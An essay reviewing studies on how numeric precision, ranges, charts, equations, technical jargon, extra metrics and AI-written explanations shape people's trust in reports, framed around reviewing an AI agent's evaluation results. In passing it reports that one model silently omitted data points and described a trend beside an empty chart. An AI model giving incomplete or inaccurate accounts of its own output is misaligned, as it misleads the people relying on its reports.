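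Experts may also lose the protection of being suspicious of excessive digits if they do not treat the agent as a speaker. Loschelder and colleagues think this suspicion probably depends on having a human counterpart whose competence the experts can question. A reviewer might think less of a colleague who reported an accuracy of 74.7500% on 400 items, but attribute the same figure from an agent to the software's default settings and read on.

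People can also object to an AI's precision for reasons unrelated to competence. *When Precision Backfires* (2026) examines tourists who get prices from an AI recommendation agent, and links precise prices to suspicions of price discrimination, depending on how much the tourists trust the AI's competence. Customers may suspect this because the price could be set against their interests. An agent that analyzes data for its own user gives that user less reason for suspicion.

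### What extra digits do to understanding

Extra digits can make a report harder to understand. Nguyen and colleagues asked 1,047 people to read three short news excerpts containing six important numbers. One group saw precise numbers, such as 28,752 students admitted out of 41,282 applicants, and the other saw them rounded to one leading digit, such as 30,000 out of 40,000. The researchers then asked everyone to recall the numbers and to estimate figures from memory, such as the percentage of applicants admitted.

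An answer counted as approximately correct if it was within 10% of the precise value, even for people who had seen only the rounded numbers. This rule put the rounded group at a disadvantage, but they still did much better.

| Numbers in the excerpts | Recalled approximately correctly | Estimated approximately correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | 49% | 27% |
| Rounded | 68% | 60% |

Some of the largest errors came from people who remembered a number's first digit but forgot how many digits it had, for example recalling 40,108 as 4,000. People who saw precise numbers were also less likely to give estimates that matched the figures they had just recalled, so the digits interfered with arithmetic as well as memory.

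A reviewer does similar arithmetic when judging whether a reported percentage looks right. If a report says a model solved 28,752 of 41,282 problems, a success rate of 79.6%, the reviewer should notice that the rate is too high, because three quarters of 41,282 is already more than 30,000. The correct rate is 69.6%. The mistake is easier to see when the counts are given as "about 29,000 of 41,000". The experiment probably overstates the difficulty for reviewers, because its participants worked from memory and a reviewer can look back at the page. Its numbers also had four to six digits, which makes them much harder to remember than a figure like 74.8%.

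Too much rounding can hide or distort a difference. Rounded to one leading digit, 71.3% and 74.8% both become 70%, and the gain disappears. Rounded to whole percentages, they become 71% and 75%, and the gain appears to be 4 points instead of 3.5. An agent should therefore calculate differences before rounding. In one of the surveys that accompanied the experiment, about 80% of people found two or three leading digits acceptable for numbers in the news, a range that includes both 75% and 74.8%.

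Quantification fixation was weaker when numbers were hard to compare. Rounding an accuracy figure makes it easier to compare, so reviewers might also give it more weight relative to a caveat that has no number.

### Giving a range instead

An agent could avoid false precision by writing "about 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of 70% to 79%". Report writers may hesitate to do this for fear that readers will trust them less. Van der Bles and colleagues used five surveys to test whether this happens, according to a LessWrong summary of *The effects of communicating uncertainty* (2020). Respondents saw a number by itself, with a numeric range, or with a verbal statement that it was uncertain.

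People who received either kind of warning saw the number as more uncertain, and the verbal statement had a stronger effect than the range. Trust fell slightly, mainly in response to the verbal statement. In the fifth survey, where the effects were smaller, no change in trust was statistically significant. Respondents' politics affected how much they trusted the numbers but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

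Ranges can even raise trust when people use a tool repeatedly. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave 51 gig drivers a tool that recommended when to work and estimated what they would earn. Some drivers saw a single estimate, while others also saw a pessimistic and an optimistic figure, based on the 10th and 90th percentiles of past earnings. Drivers who saw ranges trusted the tool more, although the researchers had expected ranges to lower trust by making the tool's errors more visible.

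The drivers could compare the estimates with their actual earnings each day, and they trusted the tool more on days when they felt they had earned at least as much as it predicted. A range may help because an ordinary bad day still falls inside it, whereas a single figure is nearly always wrong by some amount. Reviewers of an analysis seldom get such quick feedback, so they may respond differently. The study was also small. Its 51 drivers were divided among four versions of the tool, and 33 of them completed all seven days.

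In the same study, one version of the tool offered a different kind of precision by replacing the estimate for the whole week with an estimate for each day. This finer breakdown made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when their trust in it was low. Agents' reports often contain similar breakdowns, such as accuracy by topic below a headline score. Each topic's accuracy is then calculated from fewer items than the headline score. If the 400 items cover ten topics equally, an accuracy of 75% on one topic has a standard error of 6.8 points.

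With language models, stating uncertainty seems to affect what people do as well as what they believe. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites several studies in which conveying uncertainty reduced reliance on a model's output. Lower reliance helps only if people become more careful about the weak results in particular. A range can help them do so because it is wider when there is less evidence. For the two tests both reported as "75.0%", the 95% interval is about 13 points either side with 40 items and 0.4 points with 40,000.

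The standard formula accounts only for chance in the selection of test items. It leaves out variation between training runs, errors in the answer key and any overlap between the test and the training data. If all 400 test items had also appeared in the training data, the formula would still give an interval of 70.5% to 79.1%, which the agent could report to one decimal place.

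## Charts, equations and technical language

An agent's report may give two accuracy figures in a sentence and repeat them in a bar chart. If readers believe the result more after seeing the chart, the chart either helped them understand the figures or impressed them by looking scientific. Equations and technical terms may also persuade readers for either reason.

### A bar chart about a cold remedy

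In 2014, Aner Tal and Brian Wansink of Cornell University published *Blinded with Science*, in which they reported that trivial charts made people believe more strongly in a drug. Dragicevic and Jansen describe the experiments and repeat two of them in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (2018). In Tal and Wansink's first experiment, about 60 people online read a paragraph about a medication that had cut the share of people catching a cold from 87% to 47%. Some also saw the two percentages as a bar chart. When asked whether the medication really reduces illness, 28 of the 29 people who saw the chart said yes, compared with 21 of the 31 who read only the text.

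The paragraph spelled out its numbers in words, which may have made them hard to absorb. In the second experiment, 56 students read about a smaller drop, from 83% to 63%, and the group without a chart got an extra sentence that repeated the percentages as numerals. Students who saw the chart still agreed more strongly that the drug was effective. In a third experiment, adding the drug's chemical formula also raised belief. Tal and Wansink concluded that charts and formulas persuade people who associate them with science.

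They also tried to rule out that the chart had helped students understand the data. About 30 minutes later, they asked the students by what percentage the drug had reduced illness and found no clear difference between the groups. Dragicevic and Jansen object that a student could answer correctly by remembering "twenty", the only round number in the paragraph, without understanding the data. The test was also too imprecise to rule out a large benefit from the chart, since the 95% confidence interval for the chart's effect on correct answers runs from −17 to 30 percentage points.

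### Whether charts inform or impress

Two formats can hold the same information but take different amounts of effort to use. In an older experiment by Spence, cited by Dragicevic and Jansen, people judged the relative difference between two quantities about as accurately from a small table as from a two-bar chart, but faster from the chart. A casual reader might therefore believe in the drug because the bars showed them that it prevents nearly half of all colds, which would be a sensible response to evidence rather than deference.

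Dragicevic and Jansen ran four replications with 623 people in total. They kept the original questions about the drug and added a test of understanding. In the test, participants imagined that 20 people who would otherwise have caught a cold took the drug, and estimated how many would still catch one. For the first drug, the correct answer is 20 × 47/87, or about 11. The last column of the table shows the typical error of people who saw the chart divided by that of people who did not. A value below 1 means the chart group understood the data better.

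| Replication | Participants | Effect of the chart on belief | Error with chart ÷ error without (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: drop from 87% to 47% | 123, international | No sign of an increase | 0.65 (0.44 to 0.98) |
| 2: drop from 83% to 63% | 164, international | No sign of an increase | 0.91 (0.63 to 1.35) |
| 3: as 2, with a clearer test | 176, international | No sign of an increase | 0.78 (0.55 to 1.08) |
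| 4: as 3 | 160, United States | Decrease | 0.97 (0.69 to 1.42) |

Across all four experiments combined, the chart probably improved understanding slightly and very probably made the text less persuasive. Only the first replication gives clear evidence of better understanding, and the chart may have helped there mainly by showing in digits the numbers that the paragraph had written as words.

The idea that charts inform people does not fully explain the 2014 result either. In the first replication, people without the chart made larger errors, but in both directions. Their average answer was 9.2 people out of 20, almost the same as the 9.1 in the chart group, so correcting the errors would not have made the drug look better on average.

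The original and the replications differ most in how people responded to the text alone. In Tal and Wansink's second experiment, students without a chart rated their belief in the drug 4.7 out of 9, while the corresponding group in the second replication rated it 6.5. Dragicevic and Jansen could not explain the gap. With only about 30 people in each group, the original experiments could have had an unusually skeptical text-only group by chance.

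It is also unclear why the chart lowered belief among the Americans. Dragicevic and Jansen wrote to some participants who had doubted the drug after seeing the chart, and three replied. Two said the reduction was too small to call the drug effective and could have come from a small sample or uncontrolled variables. The researchers suggest that a bar labeled "Control" may have reminded people that the numbers came from a clinical trial and should be read with caution. A chart might occasionally prompt reviewers to examine an analysis more carefully.

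### The standing of the 2014 paper

Wansink's other work is a reason to be wary of *Blinded with Science*. The Conversation's *Retraction of a journal article doesn't make its findings false* (2018) reported that journals had retracted 13 of his publications and corrected 15, after allegations that included data manipulation. *Blinded with Science* had not been retracted as of March 2018, according to Discover's *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper Has Made Some Ironic Retractions*. Tal told the magazine that he had designed, run and analyzed the study himself, and that another researcher had reanalyzed one of the datasets and found the same results.

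A reanalysis can confirm the calculations, but testing whether the effect recurs requires new participants. *Blinded with science*, an entry in FORRT's catalog of replications, lists only one attempt, by Dragicevic and Jansen, and records it as failed. That failure is a stronger reason to doubt the finding than the retraction of Wansink's other papers.

### A meaningless equation

Kimmo Eriksson, who moved from pure mathematics to the social sciences in mid-career, suspected that researchers there were too much in awe of mathematics. *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested this on 200 American adults with a master's degree or doctorate. Each read two abstracts from well-cited papers, one about food sharing among foragers and one about the job prospects of former prisoners, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One abstract, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence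 introducing a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and an equation. Eriksson had adapted the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and its symbols didn't correspond to anything in either abstract.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 points |
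| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 points |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 points |
| All | 200 | 4.7 points |

The advantage was statistically significant overall, for humanities and social science, and for the "other" group. The result for medicine is inconclusive, since 16 people are too few to distinguish no effect from an advantage of 10 points. The estimate for mathematics, science and technology is more precise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to 3 points, but a small advantage is still possible.

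People who had read more than 100 research reports were at least as impressed by the equation as those who had read between 10 and 100. Mathematical training seems a likely reason for the difference between fields, but Eriksson did not test this, and people who choose technical degrees may differ in other ways. The pattern appears to rest on a single experiment, with no published replication.

An equation in an agent's report, such as the formula for the standard error, is usually correct. But a reviewer who can't follow the equation can't tell whether it has anything to do with the analysis.

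### Irrelevant brain science

Experiments on neuroscience explanations give better evidence about technical language, because other researchers have repeated them many times. Deena Weisberg and colleagues began this work in 2008 with *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*. One of their examples was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching their point of view, while the bad one only restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. Some participants also read that brain scans linked the curse to "frontal lobe brain circuitry", which does not explain why it happens.

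*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the results of Weisberg and colleagues, who tested 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding a sentence about the brain made bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and students, but not to the experts, who found good explanations less satisfying with the added sentence.

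Väth and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 430 people, whose expertise ranged from no high school diploma to a research or teaching post in neuroscience. Irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings of explanations among people with less expertise, and the effect shrank as expertise increased. Unlike Weisberg and colleagues, they found no clear sign that it raised ratings more for bad explanations than for good ones.

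Their classroom data come from 887 biology and biochemistry students, who each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2 between 2008 and 2022. The good explanation scored 0.83 by itself and only 0.28 with the brain sentence, while the bad one scored close to zero either way. Online participants with similar education showed much the same pattern for this example. In the online study, average ratings varied about as much between examples as between good and bad explanations, so an experiment that uses a single example can easily mislead.

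Väth and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, which combined 60 experiments and found a mild but reliable effect among laypeople. It is less clear what kind of irrelevant material is needed to produce the effect. In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor report that adding technical jargon to a plain reference to the brain does not make it more appealing. Väth and colleagues describe later experiments in which the same group found a similar preference in several sciences for explanations that refer to a more basic level, even when the reference is irrelevant. People may therefore be responding to an impression of depth rather than to difficult words.

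Brain images seem to do little to make an article more convincing. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) repeated a well-known experiment in which a brain image had done so, and found almost no effect across ten replications with nearly 2,000 people. Farah and Hook (2013) argue in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"* that a brain image can contain relevant information, and that people who find it persuasive for that reason are not being fooled.

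An agent could write that accuracy rose "because the new model makes fewer mistakes on difficult items", which only restates the result. Adding that the improvement "involves the attention heads in the middle layers" (components inside the model) makes the sentence sound like an explanation, but it would be one only if the agent had, for instance, disabled those components and seen the gain disappear. Accurate but irrelevant detail on a dashboard could create the same impression of depth.

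### Charts made by an AI

The drug chart was correct and easy to read, but AI-generated charts may be neither. In *Vibe Visualizing* (Lee, Ward and colleagues, 2026), 20 people with no training in data analysis or design used ChatGPT to explore data on movies or cars. Each person completed three tasks, such as showing a film investor which genres perform better, and wrote three to five insights per task. The 60 sessions produced 178 charts, which three researchers with design experience examined.

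They found an average of 1.89 design flaws per chart. The most common were missing units (70 cases), labels that did not suit the data, such as budgets in scientific notation (68), and truncated axes (50). Another 22 charts were impossible to interpret, and 20 supported little or no interpretation. ChatGPT did not identify any of these 42 charts as a problem, although it suggested an optional improvement for 30 of them.

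Participants nevertheless rated their confidence in the output at 3.73 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 3.93. In interviews, eight of them linked their trust to how clear the charts looked. One called the charts "very understandable, clear and easy to understand", although the charts averaged 2.4 design flaws. Some participants took "clear" to mean that they could read the labels, but readable labels don't show whether the axis or the calculation is right.

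Eight participants expressed doubts about ChatGPT, but Lee and colleagues counted only three attempts to verify data across all 60 sessions. In these, participants mostly asked ChatGPT to give its equations or explain how it had combined the values. Participants usually reacted only when something looked wrong.

Some of the most serious problems were invisible to the person reading the chart. Two participants got almost identical line charts of movie budgets and revenues over time, but with opposite trends, because ChatGPT had plotted the yearly average for one and the yearly total for the other. Suppose a studio makes 10 films costing $50 million each in one year and 20 films costing $40 million each in the next. Its total spending rises from $500 million to $800 million while its average budget falls. Both lines would be accurate, and a reader who saw only one would have no reason to suspect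 the other existed.

Despite the number of flaws, only 11 of the at least 180 insights participants wrote down were factually incorrect. Ten of the 11 came from charts that were cluttered, poorly designed or hard to use, and none was copied from ChatGPT, so participants were misreading the charts themselves. The study had no comparison group that received the same results as text, so it can't show that the charts made people more trusting.

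Lee and colleagues then gave the 60 opening requests to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini's charts averaged 0.72 flaws and Claude's averaged 1.05, compared with 2.47 for ChatGPT's opening charts. But Claude often left out data points without saying so, and in one case it described "the strong downward slope you see" beside an empty chart. Newer models may draw better charts, but readers would not be able to tell from a tidier design which data a model had left out.

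### An axis from 70% to 75%

A truncated axis, which starts above zero, can mislead readers of a bar chart because they judge values by the lengths of the bars. If the agent plots the old model's accuracy of 71.3% and the new model's 74.8% on an axis from 70% to 75%, the bars are 1.3 and 4.8 units tall. The new model's bar is then about 3.7 times as tall as the old one's, although its accuracy is only 1.05 times as high. The agent can produce almost any ratio by moving the starting point.

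| Axis starts at | Height of the new bar ÷ height of the old bar |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.05 |
| 60% | 1.31 |
| 70% | 3.69 |
| 71% | 12.67 |

Dragicevic and Jansen think earlier research has established that this kind of distortion misleads readers. Tal and Wansink showed some of their students a version of the drug chart with a truncated axis and found no significant difference, but they had only 56 students split among several versions, too few to detect a modest difference.

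Not every axis should start at zero. An improvement from 99.0% to 99.9% removes nine out of ten errors, but on an axis from zero the two bars would look the same. Dots don't need an axis that starts at zero, because readers judge them by position rather than length, and they leave room for confidence intervals. The old model's interval runs from about 67% to 76% and the new one's from about 70% to 79%. An axis from 70% to 75% exaggerates the gain and also cuts off both intervals, so readers can't see how uncertain the gain is.

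### Which effects hold up, and for whom

The effect of irrelevant scientific explanation on people who lack expertise in the subject is the best supported, but it is small, and most of the experiments with Weisberg and colleagues' materials measured how satisfying people found an explanation, not whether they would act on it. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, also found that people judged a neuroscience study sound when its result agreed with their prior beliefs and criticized the same study when it did not. A reviewer who hopes a change has worked may therefore be easier to satisfy than one who expects it to fail.

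There is no good evidence that an accurate chart persuades people just by being present, and replications have not supported the finding that brain images do. Eriksson's equation effect is plausible for readers without technical training, but it needs to be replicated. Misleading axes and undisclosed calculations are a more concrete danger than a chart's scientific appearance, because they can lead a careful reader to the wrong answer.

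Expertise offers some protection if it is in the relevant field. All of Eriksson's participants had postgraduate degrees, but many preferred the abstract with the nonsense equation. A machine-learning researcher might dismiss an empty remark about attention heads but accept one about gene regulation in an agent's analysis of biological data. Even specialists can be lenient. In Väth and colleagues' online study, some of the neuroscientists gave two or three points out of three to explanations that only repeated the result.

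## Metrics and explanations that accompany an AI's answer

The metrics, charts and explanations around an accuracy figure in an agent's report can all be correct without helping the reviewer decide whether the result is sound. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, study "trust junk", accurate detail that raises trust in a model but is irrelevant to judging it.

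### A model that failed every Black man

Correll and colleagues tested whether such detail could win support for a model that nobody should use. Their data covered 20,000 people who took the bar exam, the licensing exam for American lawyers, between 1991 and 1997. The model predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass. It did not use grades, test scores or law school.

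In an online experiment, 83 participants each judged whether eight candidates would pass. Everyone saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and the name of a prestigious university whose computer scientists had supposedly developed the model. One group saw nothing else. A second group also saw statistics on the model's performance, including its overall accuracy of 93.7%. A third saw those statistics, charts of the candidate's scores, and short profiles of three similar candidates.

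The extra detail was accurate but gave a false impression. The charts covered every attribute in the data, which implied that the model used them all. The profiles showed how similar candidates had actually done on the exam rather than the model's predictions for them. This helped hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail, including the many who had passed.

| What participants saw | People | Agreed with the model | Trust score | Rated fair across races (1 to 7) |
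|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile and prediction | 28 | 69.5% (first two groups combined) | 16.8 | 3.9 |
| The same, plus accuracy statistics | 27 | 69.5% (first two groups combined) | 20.1 | 4.8 |
| The same, plus charts and similar candidates | 28 | 82.6% | 25.3 | 4.8 |

Participants who saw everything agreed with the model significantly more often than the other two groups. Accuracy statistics alone did not significantly raise agreement, and the group that saw only these statistics had a trust score that did not differ significantly from that of either other group. The groups differed in their ratings of racial fairness, but not in their ratings of gender bias, overall bias or ethics.

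Participants who saw all the detail also overrelied on the model more, wrongly following it in 89.3% of errors, compared with 75.3% in the other groups. Correll and colleagues do not say whether these are shares of the model's errors or of the participants' own. The other averages they report fit the second reading better, which would mean that about nine in ten of the mistakes people made with all the detail came from following the model.

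In the group with the least information, 12 of the 28 participants wrote that something seemed wrong with how the model treated race or gender, a higher share than in the other groups. Only three participants, one in each group, partly identified the rule behind the predictions, and nobody identified it fully.

With only 27 or 28 people in each group, the experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three quarters of a standard deviation and would often miss smaller ones, so the accuracy statistics may have had a modest effect that went undetected. Because the third group received several additions at once, the results can't show whether the charts, the similar candidates or the amount of material raised agreement.

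### Why 93.7% accuracy was worse than passing everyone

A rule that predicted a pass for every candidate would have been 94.8% accurate, because about 948 of every 1,000 candidates passed. An accuracy of 93.7% sounds good, but it is lower than this rule would have achieved without using any information about the candidates.

The model differs from this rule only in its predictions for Black men. It corrects the rule's error for each Black man who failed and makes a new error for each one who passed. The model was right about 937 times in 1,000, 11 fewer than the rule, so in every 1,000 candidates about 11 more Black men passed than failed. Discriminating against Black men made the model less accurate, and its score stayed high only because they were a small share of the candidates and nearly everyone else passed.

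The same problem could affect the agent's test of 400 items. If each item is a yes-or-no question and the right answer is "no" for 300 of them, a program that always answered "no" would score 75%, one item better than the new model's 299. A confidence interval, a bar chart or a third significant digit would not reveal this. The reviewer also needs to know what share of the items have the most common answer.

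### Faith in numbers that nobody explained

The bar exam participants could tell what an accuracy of 93.7% referred to, but *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) tested numbers that came with no explanation. (XAI, or explainable AI, is the field that tries to make AI decisions understandable.) Participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots made identical moves but displayed different messages. One gave a reason for each move, another only stated the move, and the third showed unlabeled numbers.

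The numbers were Q-values, the program's learned estimates of how good each available move was. Participants didn't know what the numbers were or which move each one belonged to. The researchers asked 96 students on an AI course and 83 people with no knowledge of AI or programming to rank the robots on qualities such as intelligence and understandability.

Participants ranked the robot that gave reasons highest overall, above both the one that gave only numbers and the one that announced its moves. The AI students found the robot with numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, but ranked it as more intelligent. Between those two, people without AI training preferred the one that announced its moves on every quality except intelligence, where they showed no significant preference.

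In *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), Ehsan and Riedl use participants' comments from the same study to argue that both groups had unwarranted faith in the numbers, for different reasons. The AI students associated numbers with a logical, algorithmic process, even when they couldn't follow it. One wrote that math had "an aura of intelligence". Many also expected to be able to use the numbers later to diagnose or predict the robot's behavior, although Q-values do not show why one move is better than another. Some of the people without AI training thought the robot seemed intelligent because they couldn't understand its numbers.

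Technical training did not protect the students here, whereas the mathematically trained participants in Eriksson's experiment were not noticeably impressed by a nonsense equation. One possible reason is that the students' course covered the method behind the robots, so they thought they should be able to use the numbers. A machine-learning specialist might react similarly to an unlabeled column of scores in an agent's log. But Ehsan and colleagues asked participants only for rankings and gave them no advice to accept or reject, so the study shows an effect on perceptions rather than on reliance.

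### Early experiments on explanations

Explainable AI was meant to help people accept an AI's good recommendations and reject its bad ones by showing them the reasons for each. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in the studies that had found a benefit, the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised. In one example, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone reached 87.0%. In such a task, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if it never helps them notice the AI's errors.

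Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) had the same imbalance. Participants predicted apartment prices with help from a statistical model. According to Bansal and colleagues, people alone were wrong by $331,000 on average, the model alone by $200,000, and people with the model by $232,000. The study used one model with two inputs and another with eight. The two-input model came closer to the true price for seven of the 12 test apartments with a listed error, even though the eight-input model might look more thorough.

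Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people for tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as they were. Participants decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Most saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and some of them also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI.

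On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words were right 88% of the time. Adding an explanation of any type, even one written by a person, did not significantly improve accuracy in any task.

These averages combine two opposite effects. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's top choice improved people's accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong. For book reviews, explanations instead raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on book reviews unaided, and the researchers suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less after seeing such obvious mistakes.

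An explanation may create trust even if it gives no reason. As evidence, Ehsan and Riedl cite a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues of "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a justification but no justifying content. The charts in the bar exam experiment were a more elaborate version, with plenty of information about the candidates but none about how the model made its decisions.

### Explanations written by language models

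Language models add supporting detail to most of their answers without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of this detail on 308 people. Participants saw a fictional model called Theta answer difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, links to sources, or both.

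| What came with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high throughout because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, but more with right ones. They also made people less likely to ask a follow-up question. When the AI was wrong, that likelihood fell from 65.3% without an explanation to 27.6% with one.

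Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans lived in Brazil, but the populations it gave were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% when it was consistent. The Brazil figures were useful because a reader could test the claim with one division. However, Kim and colleagues did not add the contradictions deliberately, so the three questions may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

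Explanations can raise confidence much more than they improve understanding. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 out of 5 without the model's explanations to 4.38 with them, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested charts paired with text, a combination similar to that in an agent's report. The researchers showed 128 people charts explaining a model's decisions, with and without a description that a language model had written from the chart. The descriptions raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and of their trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. These were self-ratings, so people may have understood the charts better or only felt that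 they did.

### Visible reasoning and length

Some language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and many products show users this reasoning or a summary of it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 high school graduates to judge an AI's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. The problems came from an Indian engineering entrance exam and were too hard for most participants to solve. Each participant saw eight answers, four of which were wrong.

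| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell the difference. The table supports this only weakly. Full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, which is an improvement. Each percentage also comes from only about 100 judgments, so a difference between two rows has a standard error of about 7 points. The apparent benefit of two-sided arguments for wrong answers is about that size and could easily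 be due to chance.

Participants in the same study called the full reasoning helpful in 56.5% of cases. They accepted 86.7% of the answers in those cases, although only half of all answers were right. When they found the reasoning unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their judgments were correct, compared with 55.8% when they found it helpful. These results show that a feeling of having understood was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. They don't prove that the reasoning misled participants, who may have called it helpful because they already believed the answer.

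There is less evidence on whether length itself makes an explanation more convincing. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research in which people favored longer, more detailed explanations. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants accepted 64.5% of answers shown with the full reasoning and 58.5% of those shown with the shorter summary, but called the full reasoning helpful less often than the summary. The summary also differed from the full reasoning in style, and the groups were small.

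Whether an answer has citations seems to affect trust more than how many it has. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT their own questions. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, but trusted answers with five no more than answers with one. Random citations, taken from other people's questions, also raised trust, though less than relevant ones did.

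### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is partly a choice about effort. A person who receives an AI's answer can accept it, check it or do the task alone, and weighs the effort of each option against the benefit of being right. In many earlier experiments, checking an explanation took about as much work as doing the task. For example, to know whether the highlighted words in a beer review are representative, a person has to read the review, and by then has done the task. Such an explanation saves no effort, so a person who would have accepted the answer without it has no new reason to check.

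The researchers tested this account in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

The highlighted route reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 × 50 squares) but made no clear difference in small and medium ones (10 × 10 and 25 × 25). The explanation helped when following the colored line to see whether it crossed a wall took much less work than solving the maze.

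In another study, participants received the same route in written directions, such as "left, up, right". These contained the same information as the colored line, but readers had to trace them square by square. Participants who received them overrelied as much as those who received no explanation. When the line changed color after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version. In large mazes, people also overrelied less when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

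These results are the strongest evidence against the view that explanations inevitably make people accept more errors. They also show that overreliance can fall without prompts that force people to think first. The written directions did not raise overreliance, which they would have done if people trusted any answer that came with an explanation. But Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately removed features that affect trust, such as information about the AI's accuracy, and an agent's report contains many of them.

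Errors are also easier to see in a maze solution than in a data analysis. Every wrong route crossed a wall, so anyone who followed the line would find the mistake. If an agent has tested a model on questions from its training data, its explanation of the gain may be fluent and consistent, with no sign of where the analysis failed.

### When a metric should help

By the same reasoning, an extra metric should improve a reviewer's judgment only if it reduces the time and effort needed to find out whether a claim is right. Reviewers then have more reason to check, and a check can separate good reports from bad ones. A metric that only makes a claim seem safer to accept should lead reviewers to check less and accept more, whether the report is good or bad.

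The bar exam display fits this prediction. To check whether the model was fair, a participant would have needed its predictions for many candidates, sorted by race and gender. The accuracy figure, the charts and the similar candidates did not make this check faster, but it would have been faster with a two-line table showing that the model passed 0% of Black men and 100% of everyone else.

Many of the extra metrics in an agent's report give the reviewer no independent check on its result. The agent might follow its 74.8% accuracy with precision, recall and an F1 score, which are other ways of summarizing right and wrong answers from the same 400 predictions. Data leakage could inflate all of these scores, so their agreement would not rule it out. A file listing the 400 items, with the model's answer and the correct answer for each, would look less impressive, but the reviewer could use it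 to recount the score and look for questions the model may have seen in training.

The sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment also made answers easier to check, since participants could follow a link instead of searching for evidence from scratch. When answers came without an explanation, adding sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. But participants opened a source in only about a quarter of cases. The random citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment show the other possibility, that a link raises trust because checking looks possible.

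*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the same AI reasoning shown as text or as a diagram that linked each premise to the conclusion it supported. The 204 participants worked on either logic puzzles in words or visual puzzles about patterns of shapes, and the reasoning was wrong for a third of the puzzles. On hard verbal puzzles, people with the diagram followed wrong reasoning about 20 percentage points less often than people with the text. The format made no significant difference on easy verbal puzzles.

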